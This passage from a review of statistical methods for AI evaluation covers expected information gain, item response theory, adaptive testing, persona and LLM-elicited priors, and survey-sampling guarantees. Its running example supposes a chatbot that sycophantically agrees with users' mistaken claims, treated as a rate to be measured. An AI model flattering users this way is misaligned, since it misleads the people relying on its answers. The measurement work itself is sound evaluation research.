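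The order of the question-answer pairs now carries no information, but the wording of each question can affect the predicted answer. An evaluator with aggressive and mild prompts would no longer have to pool them or group them by hand. A predictor trained on many chatbots could learn how strongly a chatbot's agreement with an aggressive user predicts its agreement with a mild one.

Training begins by shuffling the question–answer pairs for each entity in the historical data and joining them into one long string of text. A pre-trained language model then learns to predict each answer from its question and all the earlier pairs. The loss counts only the words of the answers, because the evaluator will choose the questions. Shuffling encourages the model to give the same forecast whatever the order of the earlier pairs, but doesn't guarantee it.

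Other researchers have used nearly the same method. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains a language model on complete survey responses in randomly sampled orders, then draws a new order for each artificial respondent it generates. Averaging over all possible orders would make the resulting distribution independent of order, even if the model's individual forecasts depended on it. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) applies the idea to decisions. Its trained model fills in the unobserved outcomes, and the algorithm takes the action that looks best in the completed data.

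### Expected information gain

A predictor that can simulate answers can also help choose which questions to ask. The usual criterion is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It is calculated from entropy, the average log loss a forecaster expects given its own probabilities. Entropy is zero for an outcome that is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin toss.

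Let Z be whatever the evaluator wants to know, and let h be the history so far. The expected information gain from asking question x is

EIG(Z; x) = H(Z | h) − E[H(Z | h, x, Y)],

where H is entropy and the expectation runs over the possible answers Y. The first term is the present uncertainty about Z. To compute the second, the predictor simulates answers to x, adds each one to the history and works out how uncertain Z would then be. Lindley's version needs an explicit prior and a likelihood to do this. Wang and colleagues use only the trained language model, with Z usually a set of answers to other questions.

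The expected gain from asking another prompt depends heavily on the choice of Z. In the running example, after 6 agreements in 20, the entropy of any single future answer is about 0.625. Asking a 21st prompt has an expected gain of only 0.0009 if Z is the 22nd answer, but 0.022 if Z is the long-run rate θ. The gain is smaller for the 22nd answer because one more answer reduces uncertainty about θ only slightly, and even knowing θ would leave most of the uncertainty about any single answer.

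Researchers can choose questions for what they reveal about future answers without adopting the predictive view. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, keeps an explicit probability distribution over a hidden vector of values for each user. It still picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the user's answers to a set of target questions.

### Why entropy alone is the wrong measure

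Wang and colleagues share the view that epistemic uncertainty comes from missing answers, and they equate it with the entropy of the whole future series. This is incorrect because that entropy also includes uncertainty from noise.

Of the two coins from earlier, coin A is known to be fair, and coin B has either two heads or two tails. The next ten tosses have an entropy of 6.93 for coin A and 0.69 for coin B. For an endless series, the entropy is infinite for coin A and still 0.69 for coin B. An observer who read these numbers as epistemic uncertainty would conclude that there was far more to learn about coin A, when there is nothing to learn about it.

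The reduction in entropy gives the right answer. Seeing one toss of coin A leaves the entropy of the later tosses unchanged, while seeing one toss of coin B reduces it from 0.69 to zero. Noise that no observation can remove appears in both terms of the formula for expected information gain and cancels. Wang and colleagues' method ranks questions by this reduction, so the error in their definition doesn't affect which questions it chooses.

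Entropy can mislead an evaluator who uses it to measure progress or decide when to stop testing. If a chatbot agreed with exactly half of its mistaken users, at random, the entropy of its future answers would never fall, and an evaluator waiting for it to fall would test forever. *VISTA* avoids this by basing the number of questions on how much information each user's answers have yielded.

### Greedy and lookahead selection

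The simplest way to use the criterion is greedy selection, in which the evaluator computes the expected information gain of every candidate question, asks the one with the highest value, records the real answer and repeats. This can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the answer to a target question is yes exactly when the answers to questions A and B match, and those two answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Learning only one of them gives the evaluator no information about the target, but learning both determines its answer. A greedy evaluator with two questions to ask would choose any question with a slight connection to the target over either A or B.

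In lookahead selection, Wang and colleagues shortlist the questions with the highest expected gain and simulate several whole conversations following each one. The language model supplies the answers, and greedy selection chooses the follow-up questions. The evaluator then asks the question whose simulated conversations had the highest average gain. In the example, if question A made the shortlist, the simulation would follow it with question B and show the value of asking both.

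The paper also proves that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information gain of the best possible set of questions. The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a question never becomes more informative because of what the evaluator has already asked. Questions A and B violate this assumption. The paper's evidence that the assumption holds in practice is that its loss curves flatten as the evaluator asks more questions. This evidence is weak, since an average curve can flatten even if some pairs of questions are far more useful together than separately.

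Both kinds of selection depend on the simulator. A further result shows that the chosen questions' performance on real answers is at least their performance in simulation minus a penalty, which grows with the mismatch between real and simulated answers. When the mismatch is large, good performance in simulation guarantees little about performance on real answers.

### Twenty questions, opinion polls and mathematics tests

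Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first is based on the game of twenty questions, and they built it by having the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 1,200 questions about each of 800 objects, such as a banana or a canoe. The second, OpinionQA, contains American survey respondents' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice political questions. The third, from the online tutoring platform EEDI, contains students' answers to 938 mathematics questions.

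In each case the predictor was a version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 70% of the objects or people, with 15% held out for testing. Each of the 10,000 trials used one held-out object or person, 20 candidate questions and 5 target questions, all picked at random. The method chose candidates one at a time, received the real answers and predicted the answers to the targets.

After four questions, the method predicted 59.9% of the target answers correctly on OpinionQA and 67.8% on the mathematics questions. Llama-3.1-8B without the special training, given randomly chosen questions, was correct on 40.9% and 60.1%. A rival method that trained the model differently and chose questions by their similarity to the targets reached 50.2% and 62.8%. These comparisons change both the training and the choice of questions, so they don't show how much either contributed. Accuracy also depended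 on the size of the underlying model. In the game of twenty questions, accuracy after four questions was 52.0% with the much older GPT-2, 61.3% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 73.8% with the eight-billion-parameter version.

The trained predictor was also well calibrated. When its forecasts were grouped by confidence after one, four and eight questions, its confidence was close to its accuracy in all three datasets, and both rose as it was given more answers. This is good evidence about its forecasts of single answers, but it can't confirm that the predictor separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because 50% forecasts for coins A and B would both be perfectly calibrated.

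Choosing which questions to ask is a more demanding test, because it depends on the predictor's estimate of how one answer would change its forecasts of others. With the trained model held fixed, selected questions gave better results than random ones in every dataset, and lookahead always did better than greedy selection. The benefit was largest for unusual answers. On target questions where fewer than 30% of the population gave the same answer as the test entity, the relative gain in accuracy was five times the gain on all questions in OpinionQA, and more than ten times in two other datasets.

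That ratio is large partly because selection helps so little on ordinary questions. If the gain on rare answers were 20%, a ratio above ten would put the overall gain below 2%. With data on the population, a predictor can already guess a typical person's typical answers, so the choice of questions hardly matters. Choosing them carefully is worthwhile when the entity departs from the pattern, for instance when a student fails at something most students find easy. It would also help an evaluator looking for an uncommon flaw in a chatbot.

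The most cautionary result comes from a comparison of three predictors in the game of twenty questions. After three questions, choosing questions by expected information gain greatly improved the specially trained model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the rival model's. With the original Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy on the rare answers by almost 15% compared with asking questions at random. A plausible explanation is that maximising a badly estimated quantity favours the questions where it is most overestimated. The original model would then pick questions whose simulated answers change its forecasts substantially without good reason, a bias that random selection avoids.

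A language model doesn't always need training on past histories. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a way to choose questions by expected information gain without additional training or data. It identifies the key challenge as keeping the calculated gain consistent with the uncertainty the language model actually shows after it receives the answer. The untrained Llama model failed because the two didn't match.

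### Information gain as a forecast of what can be learned

Expected information gain is a forecast, even with a good predictor. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticises the common practice of treating it as the amount of uncertainty that unlimited data would remove.

The running example shows the difficulty. The expected gain about θ from the next answer is 0.022. This is also how much learning θ exactly would lower the entropy of one answer, averaged over the evaluator's posterior. But θ has only one true value. If it is 0.15, learning it would lower the entropy from 0.625 to 0.423, a fall of 0.20, which is nine times the average. If it is 0.5, the entropy would rise to 0.693, because the chatbot would be less predictable than the evaluator thought. Both values lie within the 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.52.

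The paper runs this comparison with a fair coin and a Beta prior after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tosses, averaging over 50 repetitions. The forecast could be far from the true long-run reduction after few tosses, but it improved with more. The model was correctly specified and the calculation was exact, so the error came only from simulating future tosses with beliefs based on little data. Expected information gain is therefore least reliable as a measure of long-run uncertainty when samples are small, which is when evaluators most want to know that uncertainty.

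Information gain was a better estimate of how much one more real observation would reveal about θ on average, which may explain why it works for choosing data. In the paper's experiments on active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled, selecting by information gain led to better predictions than selecting by entropy, even though entropy happened to be the better estimate of the long-run reduction. Someone choosing the next question needs to know which one will teach the most now, so errors in estimating the long-run reduction do little harm.

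The critique therefore does not undermine most of Wang and colleagues' results, because they used information gain to choose a handful of questions and judged those choices by real answers. It is a reason to doubt claims such as "0.022 units of uncertainty about this model's sycophancy remain".

The paper adds that the amount of reducible uncertainty depends on how the evaluator will collect data. An evaluator who only ever uses mild prompts can't remove the uncertainty about aggressive ones, however many answers they collect. To state the amount, one has to specify a loss function, a method of updating forecasts and a policy for gathering data. If the updating is exactly Bayesian, the model is correct and the policy covers all kinds of prompts, the amount stops depending on the policy as the data grows without limit. The paper describes these conditions as very strict.

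### Choosing whom to ask as well as what

A survey organisation usually wants to know about a population, and it pays for each person it contacts. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups. In each round, the system picks one question and a limited share of the respondents to answer it.

The criterion measures uncertainty by adding up the entropies of every respondent's answers to a set of held-out questions. A language model trained in the way Wang and colleagues describe then estimates how much each candidate question would reduce that sum. Adding separate entropies ignores how one respondent's answers are related. Ten tosses of coin B would count as 6.93, the same as ten tosses of coin A, instead of 0.69. The reduction after one toss still differs between the coins, but it overstates how much the observer has learned, so the criterion favours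 questions that are informative about many held-out questions at once.

A second network represents respondents, their demographic characteristics and their answers as points in a graph and passes information along the links between them. The system uses this network to group similar respondents, then questions one respondent from each group. It fills in the answers of everyone it didn't ask and adds those answers to their histories before the next round.

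Ding and colleagues trained the system on respondents from the American South and tested it on the West, using three opinion surveys. On an election survey, with 10% of respondents questioned in each round, the system was 17.1% more accurate in relative terms than the best alternative after the first round and 12.6% more accurate after the fourth. As with single respondents, questioning mainly improved predictions for unusual people. When the system filled in every answer on the election survey without questioning anyone, its accuracy was already 76.0%, and questioning everyone raised it only to 80.6%. For the 5% of respondents whose own answers helped most, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 90.9%.

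Filling in missing answers with guesses is risky. In one comparison, the language model guessed each unasked respondent's answer from their own history, and later rounds treated the guess as real. Accuracy did not consistently improve, and the forecasts often became overconfident, especially when the system questioned few people. Predictive resampling also treats simulated answers as real, but it does many runs and uses the spread between them to express the uncertainty. A single set of guesses loses that spread. The graph network's guesses worked better, presumably because they draw on real answers from similar people, which are new evidence.

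Lookahead improved accuracy much less than it had for single respondents. With 10% of respondents questioned per round, accuracy over all respondents after four rounds was 48.8% with greedy selection and 48.5% with lookahead. For the most sensitive 5%, lookahead did better (33.6% against 32.2%), but it did worse when half of the respondents were questioned (54.2% against 56.1%). Ding and colleagues conclude that the gains don't justify the extra computation.

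### People and objects as test cases

These tests of adaptive questioning all concerned people and objects, and none measured a latent property of an AI model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers in twenty questions, but the hidden quantity was the object's identity, not a trait of Claude. The closest application to AI models is *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (2024), which predicts a model's unseen benchmark scores from the ones already observed.

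The method assumes that the order of questions doesn't matter, and AI models can satisfy this assumption better than people do. Survey respondents remember earlier questions and may adjust their later answers. But an evaluator can put each prompt to a chatbot in a fresh conversation, so that no earlier prompt can influence the answer.

Finding suitable histories is a greater obstacle. The method uses earlier entities to learn what a new one of the same kind might be like, but a new chatbot may differ from its predecessors because its developer trained it differently. Suppose the earlier chatbots nearly all agreed with about 5% of mistaken users, and the evaluator learned from them an urn with 5 "agree" balls and 95 "not" balls. After a new chatbot agreed 6 times in 20, the forecast would be only 0.09, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.15. If the chatbot's true rate were 0.30, the evaluator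 would be confidently wrong and would need to see 300 agreements in 1,000 prompts before the forecast rose to 0.28.

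## The case for explicit priors on the hidden property

With the urn learned from earlier chatbots, the forecast was only 0.09 for a new chatbot that had agreed with 6 of 20 mistaken users. An evaluator who can see the prior behind that forecast, Beta(5,95), can also see that it leaves almost no room for a chatbot unlike its predecessors. One fix is to give the learned prior a weight of 90% and a uniform prior the other 10%. The observed answers are about 40 times as probable under the uniform prior, so after the 20 prompts its weight rises from 10% to 82% and the forecast becomes 0.28, which the learned urn alone reached only after 1,000 prompts.

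Someone who uses only forecasts could average the forecasts for two urns and get the same numbers. Defenders of explicit priors would answer that the fault was easy to find because the prior was a written statement about a named property. A person who knows chatbots but not forecasting methods can read that statement and object to it. Bayes' rule updates such a prior exactly, so the order of the answers can't matter and the forecasts can't drift. Expert knowledge can also supply a prior when there are no past answers to train a predictor on.

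An explicit prior can still be wrong. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which evaluates language models with a uniform prior, suggests that priors from past runs or from experts could reduce the number of trials needed. It adds that evaluators must choose and report these priors carefully to avoid hidden bias.

### Item response theory

Educational testing has the most developed models of this kind. Item response theory gives each test taker a level on a hidden scale and gives each question, or item, parameters of its own. In the two-parameter logistic model, a test taker at level t gives a positive response, such as a correct answer, with probability

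P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(t − b))).

The difficulty b is the level at which this probability is one half, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the formula to language models and benchmark questions.

In the running example, t can be a chatbot's level of sycophancy, and a positive response is agreement with a mistaken user. Unlike the rate θ, t can be any number. The value of b is high for a gentle prompt, because only a very sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user, and low for an aggressive prompt.

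Suppose the evaluator considers just three levels and sends a gentle prompt with a = 2 and b = 1. The chatbot agrees, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior in the last column.

| Level t | Prior | Probability of agreement | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.0045 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.0596 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.1250 | 0.66 |

The products add up to 0.189, which is the forecast the evaluator would have made before seeing the answer. For a second prompt of the same kind, the forecast is now 0.37. If the prompt had been an aggressive one with b = −1, agreement would have raised the probability of the top level only from 0.25 to 0.30, since most chatbots agree with such a prompt. In the urn, agreement counts as equal evidence for either kind of prompt.

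If the model is right, a test taker's level doesn't depend on which questions the evaluator asked. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, call this invariance. Invariance lets an evaluator compare a chatbot that received mostly aggressive prompts with one that received mostly gentle ones, which raw rates of agreement don't allow. The scale can also track a system over time. In one of their examples, the estimated safety level of GPT-3.5 rose to 0.99 in June 2023 and fell to 0.02 with the November update.

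Truong and colleagues stress that invariance is an aspiration. It fails if the questions measure several traits but the measurement model includes only one, or if the answer to one question directly affects the answer to another. It also fails if a question works differently for different groups of test takers with the same level of the trait. They consider the last problem especially relevant to AI, because AI models differ in architecture and training far more than people taking an ordinary exam differ from one another.

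The explicit parameters also help evaluators find faulty questions. Statistical checks of this kind flagged about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, where the errors included marking "$7.00" wrong and "$7" right. According to Truong and colleagues, removing those questions moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among eleven models. Removal alone can't explain the reported rise in its score from 80.9% to 94.6%, because the score would have reached only 88.7% even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every deleted question.

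### Adaptive testing

Item response theory is also the basis of computerised adaptive testing. In the calibration phase, testers estimate a and b for every question from the answers of many earlier test takers. During the test, the computer estimates a new test taker's level after each answer and picks the next question to suit that level.

The usual criterion is Fisher information, which measures how much an answer adds to the precision of the estimate of t. In the two-parameter model it equals a²P(1 − P). For a chatbot at level 0 and questions with a = 2, the information is 1.00 if b = 0, 0.42 if b = 1 and 0.01 if b = 3. An evaluator learns almost nothing from a prompt so gentle that the chatbot is nearly certain to correct the user.

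Choosing questions adaptively can greatly reduce the number a test needs. Truong and colleagues describe a children's reading test that needed 75 adaptively chosen questions to reach a reliability of 0.9, compared with 125 random ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated levels that reflects real differences between test takers. In a study of 172 language models on 22 benchmarks, adaptive testing estimated benchmark accuracy to within 2% using between 1% and 18% of the questions. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 questions, adaptive testing reached a reliability of 0.95 after about 31 questions, whereas random selection had not reached that level after 50.

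These figures depend on calibration, so the approach still needs past answers to the questions, though none from a new test taker. Researchers are trying to remove this requirement by predicting a question's difficulty from its wording. For reading comprehension, Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty, but they note that nobody has tested such predictions on open-ended or interactive tasks.

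### Traits that can be too weak or too strong

The logistic formula assumes that a higher level always makes success more likely. This suits abilities but not many propensities. A chatbot that is too ready to agree will endorse its users' mistakes, and one that is too reluctant will reject their valid corrections. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band of suitable levels, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two logistic curves:

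P(success) = A × σ(a′(t − l)) × σ(a′(u − t)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a′ is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to one half at the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

The example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. On a scale where positive numbers mean aversion to risk, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the probability of choosing correctly is 1 at level −1, about 0.54 at either end of the band and 0.04 at level 3.

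When a question has both a lower and an upper limit, a wrong answer is ambiguous because the test taker could have too little of the trait or too much. Suppose that the test taker answers correctly exactly when its level is between −1 and 1, and that the evaluator starts with equal probabilities on levels −2, 0 and 2. A wrong answer rules out level 0 and leaves each of the others with a probability of one half. A probability distribution can express this uncertainty, but a single estimate can't. The evaluator could then distinguish the two remaining levels with a question that has a limit on only one side.

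Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not use a prior. They reported the trait level that made the observed answers most probable, which can produce extreme estimates. In one test, they instructed OpenAI's o1 to be extremely reticent and measured its ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. The estimate was −13.68, with an uncertainty of 393, on a scale whose written descriptions run from −3 to 3. Any prior concentrated on that range would have prevented such an extreme estimate.

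The experiments used system prompts to push each of twelve language models toward seven levels of each of four traits. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the intended and estimated levels was at least 0.9. This shows that the scale detects deliberate changes in a trait, but not that it accurately measures the trait in a model that hasn't been prompted to change.

Prediction is a better test of that. The researchers trained classifiers to forecast which questions a model would get right, first from the abilities each question required and then from both those abilities and the bands. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks absent from the training data, adding the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks the classifier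 had already seen, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from chance. The traits therefore carry a little information that transfers to new tasks.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 traits, from risk aversion and agreeableness to the need for power, with 8,376 questions. GPT-4o wrote each question with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged the question's band without seeing the intended one. Both ends of the two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. Since both models worked from the same written descriptions, this agreement shows only that the questions are consistent with the descriptions. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the bands have no ground truth.

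### A dictionary of personas

Romero and colleagues chose general traits because a few of them can explain a lot, whereas describing individual personas would take hundreds of possibly redundant properties. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) does the opposite. Its hidden variable is the persona, out of a dictionary of 2,058, that a survey respondent most resembles, so it has no scale.

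Each persona is a profile of a real American who had answered more than 500 questions in an earlier study. For every persona, the language model GPT-5-mini estimated the probabilities of the four possible answers to each of 91 survey questions about values. This produced 187,278 distributions before the first respondent took part.

Updating works as in the table above, with 2,058 rows instead of three. The forecast for any other question is the average of the personas' distributions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Both steps are exact and fast. They assume that a respondent's answers are independent given the persona, just as item response theory assumes they are independent given the level t.

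The tests used 17,692 respondents to a worldwide survey on topics such as family, religion and work. Each method had to predict a person's answers to five target questions after asking some of the other 86. Both the greedy and fixed methods used the same persona model to choose questions, but the greedy method tailored them to each respondent's answers, while the fixed method chose one list in advance for everyone. The table shows their log loss and that of the strongest classical adaptive test, an item response model with three traits.

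| Method | 5 questions | 10 | 15 | 20 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, greedy | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Personas, fixed list | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 0.998 |
| Classical adaptive test | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.006 |

After five questions, the greedy method had a log loss of 1.019, compared with 1.044 for the classical test. Nearly half of that 0.025 lead came from the personas, which scored 1.033 even with random questions. The lead is modest. The greedy method typically gave the answer that occurred a probability of 36.1%, compared with 35.2% for the classical test. Giving each of the four answers a probability of 1/4 would score 1.386.

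The researchers gave the classical test a good chance to do well by calibrating it on more than 70,000 respondents. They used the same data to set the personas' starting weights by empirical Bayes, which increased the weight of personas that resembled real people. A language model can supply answer distributions for a new question immediately, so Wang, Wu and Zeevi argue that the method suits situations without past data. The results on real respondents don't test this, because an evaluator with no past respondents would have to start from equal weights on all the personas, which the researchers did only for artificial respondents.

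### When a fixed list beats tailored questions

The fixed list had overtaken the greedy method by 15 questions, and at 20 it scored 0.977 against the greedy method's 0.999 (lower is better). It also did better with 20 answers than any persona method did with all 86. If a Bayesian model is correct, more answers can't make its forecasts worse on average, so the personas must have misrepresented real people in some respects.

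The researchers confirmed this with artificial respondents generated from the personas so that the model was exactly right. The greedy method then scored best at every number of questions from 5 to 50. At 20 questions, it scored 1.043 and the fixed list scored 1.074 (lower is better).

Wang, Wu and Zeevi attribute this to greedy selection committing too early. Suppose the personas fall into a religious group and a secular one, and a respondent is devout but holds liberal views on the family, a combination that is rare in the dictionary. A few answers about religion could bring the religious group's weight to 97%. The entropy over the two groups is then only 0.13 nats, so the expected information gain from checking the group is at most 0.13. A question that divides the religious personas evenly can have an expected gain of up to 0.69. The greedy method therefore keeps asking questions that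 distinguish between types of traditional believer, and puts off the questions about family life that would expose the mistake. A fixed list includes those questions regardless of earlier answers.

Overconfident personas make this much worse. In one variation, each persona gave 90% to its most likely answer and divided the rest equally among the other three. A single answer can then favour one persona over another by 27 to 1. After 20 greedy questions, the log loss was 1.399, worse than giving all four answers equal probability. GPT-5-mini's full distributions, which were less extreme, had a log loss of 0.984 on the same sample of respondents.

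The crossover comes from a single random choice of five target questions, and the small margins of error reflect only the number of respondents. With other targets, it might occur earlier or later. But the general effect also appears in much simpler models. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compared adaptive and random choices of data for fitting curves. Choosing data adaptively sped up learning when the assumed type of curve was right, but led to worse predictions than random sampling when the assumed type was too simple.

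Predictors without an explicit prior have the same weakness, as the untrained Llama model showed in the game of twenty questions. An evaluator who doubts the prior could select the first few prompts greedily and then switch to a varied list chosen in advance.

### Asking a language model for the prior

In the persona method, a language model supplies the answers each type of person would give. Other researchers ask a language model for the prior itself. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested such priors on 178 statistics from databases on health, jobs and company finance. One was the average funding of non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. They combined such conditions at random so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers during training.

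Renda and colleagues asked six models for estimates in the form of probability distributions and compared them with those of a statistician who started from an almost flat prior and saw a few random records. They conclude that the models' priors were, on average, about as informative as five records, but the results varied widely by subject. The prior from OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five records for 74% of the health statistics, but for only 37% of those on jobs. It came closer than an estimate from 30 records for 38% of the health statistics and 9% of those on jobs.

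A weak prior can still be useful when combined with data. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's prior and a flat prior with the same five records, o4-mini's did better about 70% of the time in all three subjects. If a language model's prior about a chatbot's sycophancy also counted as much as five observations, it would have a fifth of the weight in the combined estimate after 20 prompts.

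The stated uncertainty was less useful. All the models tended to overestimate, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) cites similar evidence from a study of eleven language models, in which intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) give the most favourable evidence for explicit priors in *AutoElicit*. They asked language models, in 100 different wordings, how strongly each of several measurements should predict a medical outcome, and combined the replies into a prior. When predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, a model with this prior reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than one with an uninformative prior. The data were private, so the language models could not have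 memorised them.

They also compared this with giving the examples to the language model and letting it predict directly. They used those predictions to work out the prior and posterior that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, was implicitly using. The implicit prior was less informative than the one the model gave when asked. The model's updating resembled Bayes' rule on a diabetes dataset but not on a heart disease dataset. Writing the prior down avoids this updating problem, because ordinary software then does the updating.

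Zou and Liu's audit is less favourable to language models' priors, partly because it compared them with the best of several standard methods that adapt to the data, a stronger competitor than an uninformative prior. It covered 18 problems, selected by a rule fixed in advance, with 20 observations each. The language model's prior clearly helped on six problems, made little difference on eight, and made predictions between 9% and 57% worse on four.

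The average of 20 replies was no more accurate than a single reply. The errors in different replies had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, whether the researchers repeated the question, reworded it or asked another company's model. Anyone who treats such replies as the opinions of 20 independent experts will therefore become very confident in a shared mistake. Capstick and colleagues' mixture of 100 wordings avoids this false confidence by keeping the spread of the replies, but it can't correct the mistake.

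The best remedy was a mixture like the evaluator's 90/10 prior for the new chatbot. It combines the language model's prior with a weak one and weights them according to the data. In all 40 combinations of problem and sample size that Zou and Liu tested, its error was at most 7.5% above that of the best method.

### Are a few traits enough?

The predictive school objects that a few named traits misdescribe varied behaviour. For example, one chatbot might give in to mistaken users about politics but never about arithmetic, while another does the reverse. If half the prompts were about each topic, a model that assigns each chatbot a single level of sycophancy would place both in the middle and forecast about a one-half chance of giving in on every question. A predictor trained on whole histories of answers could learn the difference between the chatbots without anyone naming it.

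Wang, Wu and Zeevi's results give this objection some support. After five questions, their best classical test with one trait had a log loss of 1.074, compared with 1.044 for the version with three. After all 86 questions, however, the two versions scored almost the same. Computation also grows exponentially with the number of traits, and the three-trait version took 95 minutes instead of 21. For capabilities, a single trait can account for much of the variation between models. Truong and colleagues cite an analysis of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across benchmarks.

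An explicit prior doesn't need to be simple. A dictionary of 2,058 personas can represent almost any pattern of answers, and it is still a prior on a hidden variable that can be updated exactly. The dictionary may not need to be that large. Merging the personas into 50 types raised the greedy method's log loss after 20 questions only from 0.984 to 0.990.

Explicit models can also be small. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model with about 12,000 parameters that gave each user a hidden variable linking their preferences about how an AI assistant should answer. After at most five questions to simulated users, the assistant's answers matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time by the study's measure, compared with 68.5% for a language model with about 8 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning to ask the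 questions. The small model's links were learned from complete profiles of earlier users, so its prior also needed past data. The language model learned by trial and error from a single final score, so the comparison provides little evidence about sequence models trained to predict answers.

Flexibility makes a prior harder to interpret. A critic can dispute the claim that most chatbots have a low level of sycophancy, but nobody can review 187,278 answer distributions one at a time. The personas also consist entirely of forecasts about observable answers, which is what de Finetti wanted people to state. An evaluator with a similar dictionary of chatbot types could not read a new chatbot's sycophancy off a scale. They would have to work out how often each type agrees with mistaken users and average those rates, which would mean measuring the property through predicted answers, as the predictive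 view recommends.

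## The case for guarantees from random sampling

A dictionary of chatbot types and an urn learned from earlier chatbots both work well only if new chatbots resemble old ones. Defenders of sampling guarantees want a result that holds even when new chatbots differ, so they ask a narrower question. The evaluator fixes a bank of, say, 1,000 prompts and defines θ as the share on which the chatbot would agree with the mistaken user. The evaluator could find θ by running all 1,000 prompts, but to save money runs a random sample and claims only what the sampling guarantees.

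The reasoning comes from opinion surveys. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) explains that survey statisticians treat the answers in the bank as fixed, so the only randomness is in which ones are observed. The evaluator makes that choice and therefore knows its probabilities. If 20 random draws give 6 agreements, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Over repeated samples, intervals computed this way contain the bank's true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is. The uniform prior gave a similar interval, from 0.15 to 0.52, but it relied on the evaluator's judgement that the answers were exchangeable, whereas here the random draw makes them exchangeable.

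Halving the width of a confidence interval from random sampling takes about four times as many answers, which can be expensive. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites a cost of $9,337 for running one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Forecasts of the model's answers to untested questions can reduce the cost, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them.

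### Predicting a score from stored answers

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient benchmark testing, and many of the methods it describes rely on forecasts from earlier models' results. In one such method, from *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026), a new model answers a few questions that earlier models have already answered. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and measures how far apart the models' answers are. It then places models with similar answers close together on a map, and a regression predicts the new model's score on the whole benchmark from its position. The basic version doesn't require marking the new model's answers.

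The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on a medical exam and a mathematics benchmark. It compares the map with the simplest alternative, the new model's score on the same few questions. In each test, the researchers excluded the new model's relatives from the stored answers.

| Questions answered | Medical: map | Medical: sample score | Mathematics: map | Mathematics: sample score |
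|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 42.9 | 14.7 | 35.3 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 64 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

After one question, the map was far more accurate than the sample score, but part of that advantage came from knowing how models usually score. On the medical exam, guessing the earlier models' average without asking any questions gave an error of 13.1 points. In mathematics, the sample score became more accurate than the map within 16 questions, and the map's error then fell only slowly. Helm and colleagues prove that their approach beats the sample score when there are enough earlier models, but the proof assumes that models close together on the map have similar scores and that every new model has close neighbours.

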